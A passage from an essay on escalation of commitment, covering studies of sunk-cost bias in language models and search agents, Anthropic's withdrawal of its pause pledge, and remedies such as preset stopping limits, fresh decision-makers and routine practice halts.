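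When two agents discussed the investment as equals, the model escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one agent decided and the other only advised. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. This may be mostly role-playing, since the instructions gave the character personal reasons to favor the division. The result for agents deciding as equals is more worrying for a company that wants a panel of agents to decide what to discard, although it comes from a single model that is now old.

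Later studies also disagree. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the model Qwen3 32B persisted with goals about as much as people did. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recommended continuing with failing projects when the description mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the higher expected value.

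In the test, gpt-oss-120B was told explicitly that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping made more economic sense. Managers of automated research rarely get such a clear description of a project's prospects, and the description they do get may come from the agents that did the work.

AI agents that have spent a long time on an approach may be less likely to abandon it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Some agents started with a record of ten steps along a dead end, and others with a neutral record of similar length. The dead-end record lowered the share of agents that switched to a productive strategy. Across nine models, the drop ranged from 0 to 63.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.5. Telling an agent that someone else had done the earlier work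 made no detectable difference.

This suggests a remedy that is easier to apply to agents than to people. A company can give the decision to a new agent that sees the current evidence, the remaining costs and a short note of what failed, but not the long history of attempts. Replacing the agent would probably not help if the new one received the same history.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Organizations can resist pressure to continue by promising in advance to stop. Anthropic committed in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed the commitment in February 2026.

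Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models, and that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic makes the usual argument that if one company stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It promises regular risk reports and public safety goals instead. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

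Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, warned that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A broader criticism is that a pledge to stop matters most when stopping has become difficult, and Anthropic's did not last until then. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen the problem.

The change was not necessarily escalation of commitment, because Anthropic's stated reason was what rivals would do next, which is a legitimate consideration, unlike money already spent. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic made the decision for that reason or used it to justify what it wanted to do anyway. The company's voluntary delay in November shows that it can still slow down without a pledge, when and for as long as it chooses.

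The episode is a weak test of advance commitments in general because Anthropic could release itself from this one. It does show that a written limit is not enough if the people it restrains can remove it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Remedies

**Limits set beforehand** work better when they are specific and hard to change. In experiments by Simonson and Staw (1992), people escalated less when they had set minimum targets in advance. The drug company AstraZeneca introduced a framework for judging its projects by criteria such as evidence about the drug's target, the drug's safety and the choice of patients. The share of its drug candidates that got through the final phase of trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company made other changes in the same period, so the framework may not explain all of the increase.

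A useful limit for the faulty filter would remove it from the data pipeline after 14 days unless a model trained with it has improved on a fresh test. The limit specifies a date, a measure and an action, and nobody has to admit a mistake when it takes effect. To make the limit harder to drop, the company could require an outside board to approve any change to it, or delay changes by 90 days so that they come too late to save a project already in trouble.

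**A new decision-maker** has less reason to defend the original choice. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline as someone else's company, 64% of students would finish the plane, compared with 85% when students imagined running it themselves. Most still wanted to continue in both cases. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested separating the first decision from later ones in a working organization and found conditional support for it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists mixed results for a 2022 test of changing who is responsible.

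People can also adopt someone else's commitment. Białek and colleagues describe a study by Olivola in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. A manager who owes a promotion to the project's founder may be just as reluctant to end the project. The new decision-maker should therefore come from outside the founder's circle and should consider whether they would start the project today, as Arkes and Blumer asked their second group. The answer should take the remaining cost into account, since a project nobody would start from nothing may still be worth finishing.

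Outside evaluators are further removed from the original decision, but METR, for example, could criticize Anthropic's evidence and had no power to stop its work. A failed comprehension audit would have automatic consequences, so managers could not simply ignore it.

**Routine practice halts** make stopping less of an admission of failure. A research company could halt one line of work for a day each quarter, restore it from a checkpoint, and see what breaks, much as Google's teams practice rollbacks. This would take about 1% of that line's working time. It would also let the company measure the time and work lost in a halt instead of guessing. Managers who overestimate those losses will demand too much evidence before ordering a halt. Nobody has shown that such drills make managers more willing to halt valuable research. A company could test this by recording how long managers take to act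 on a planted error before and after the drills begin.
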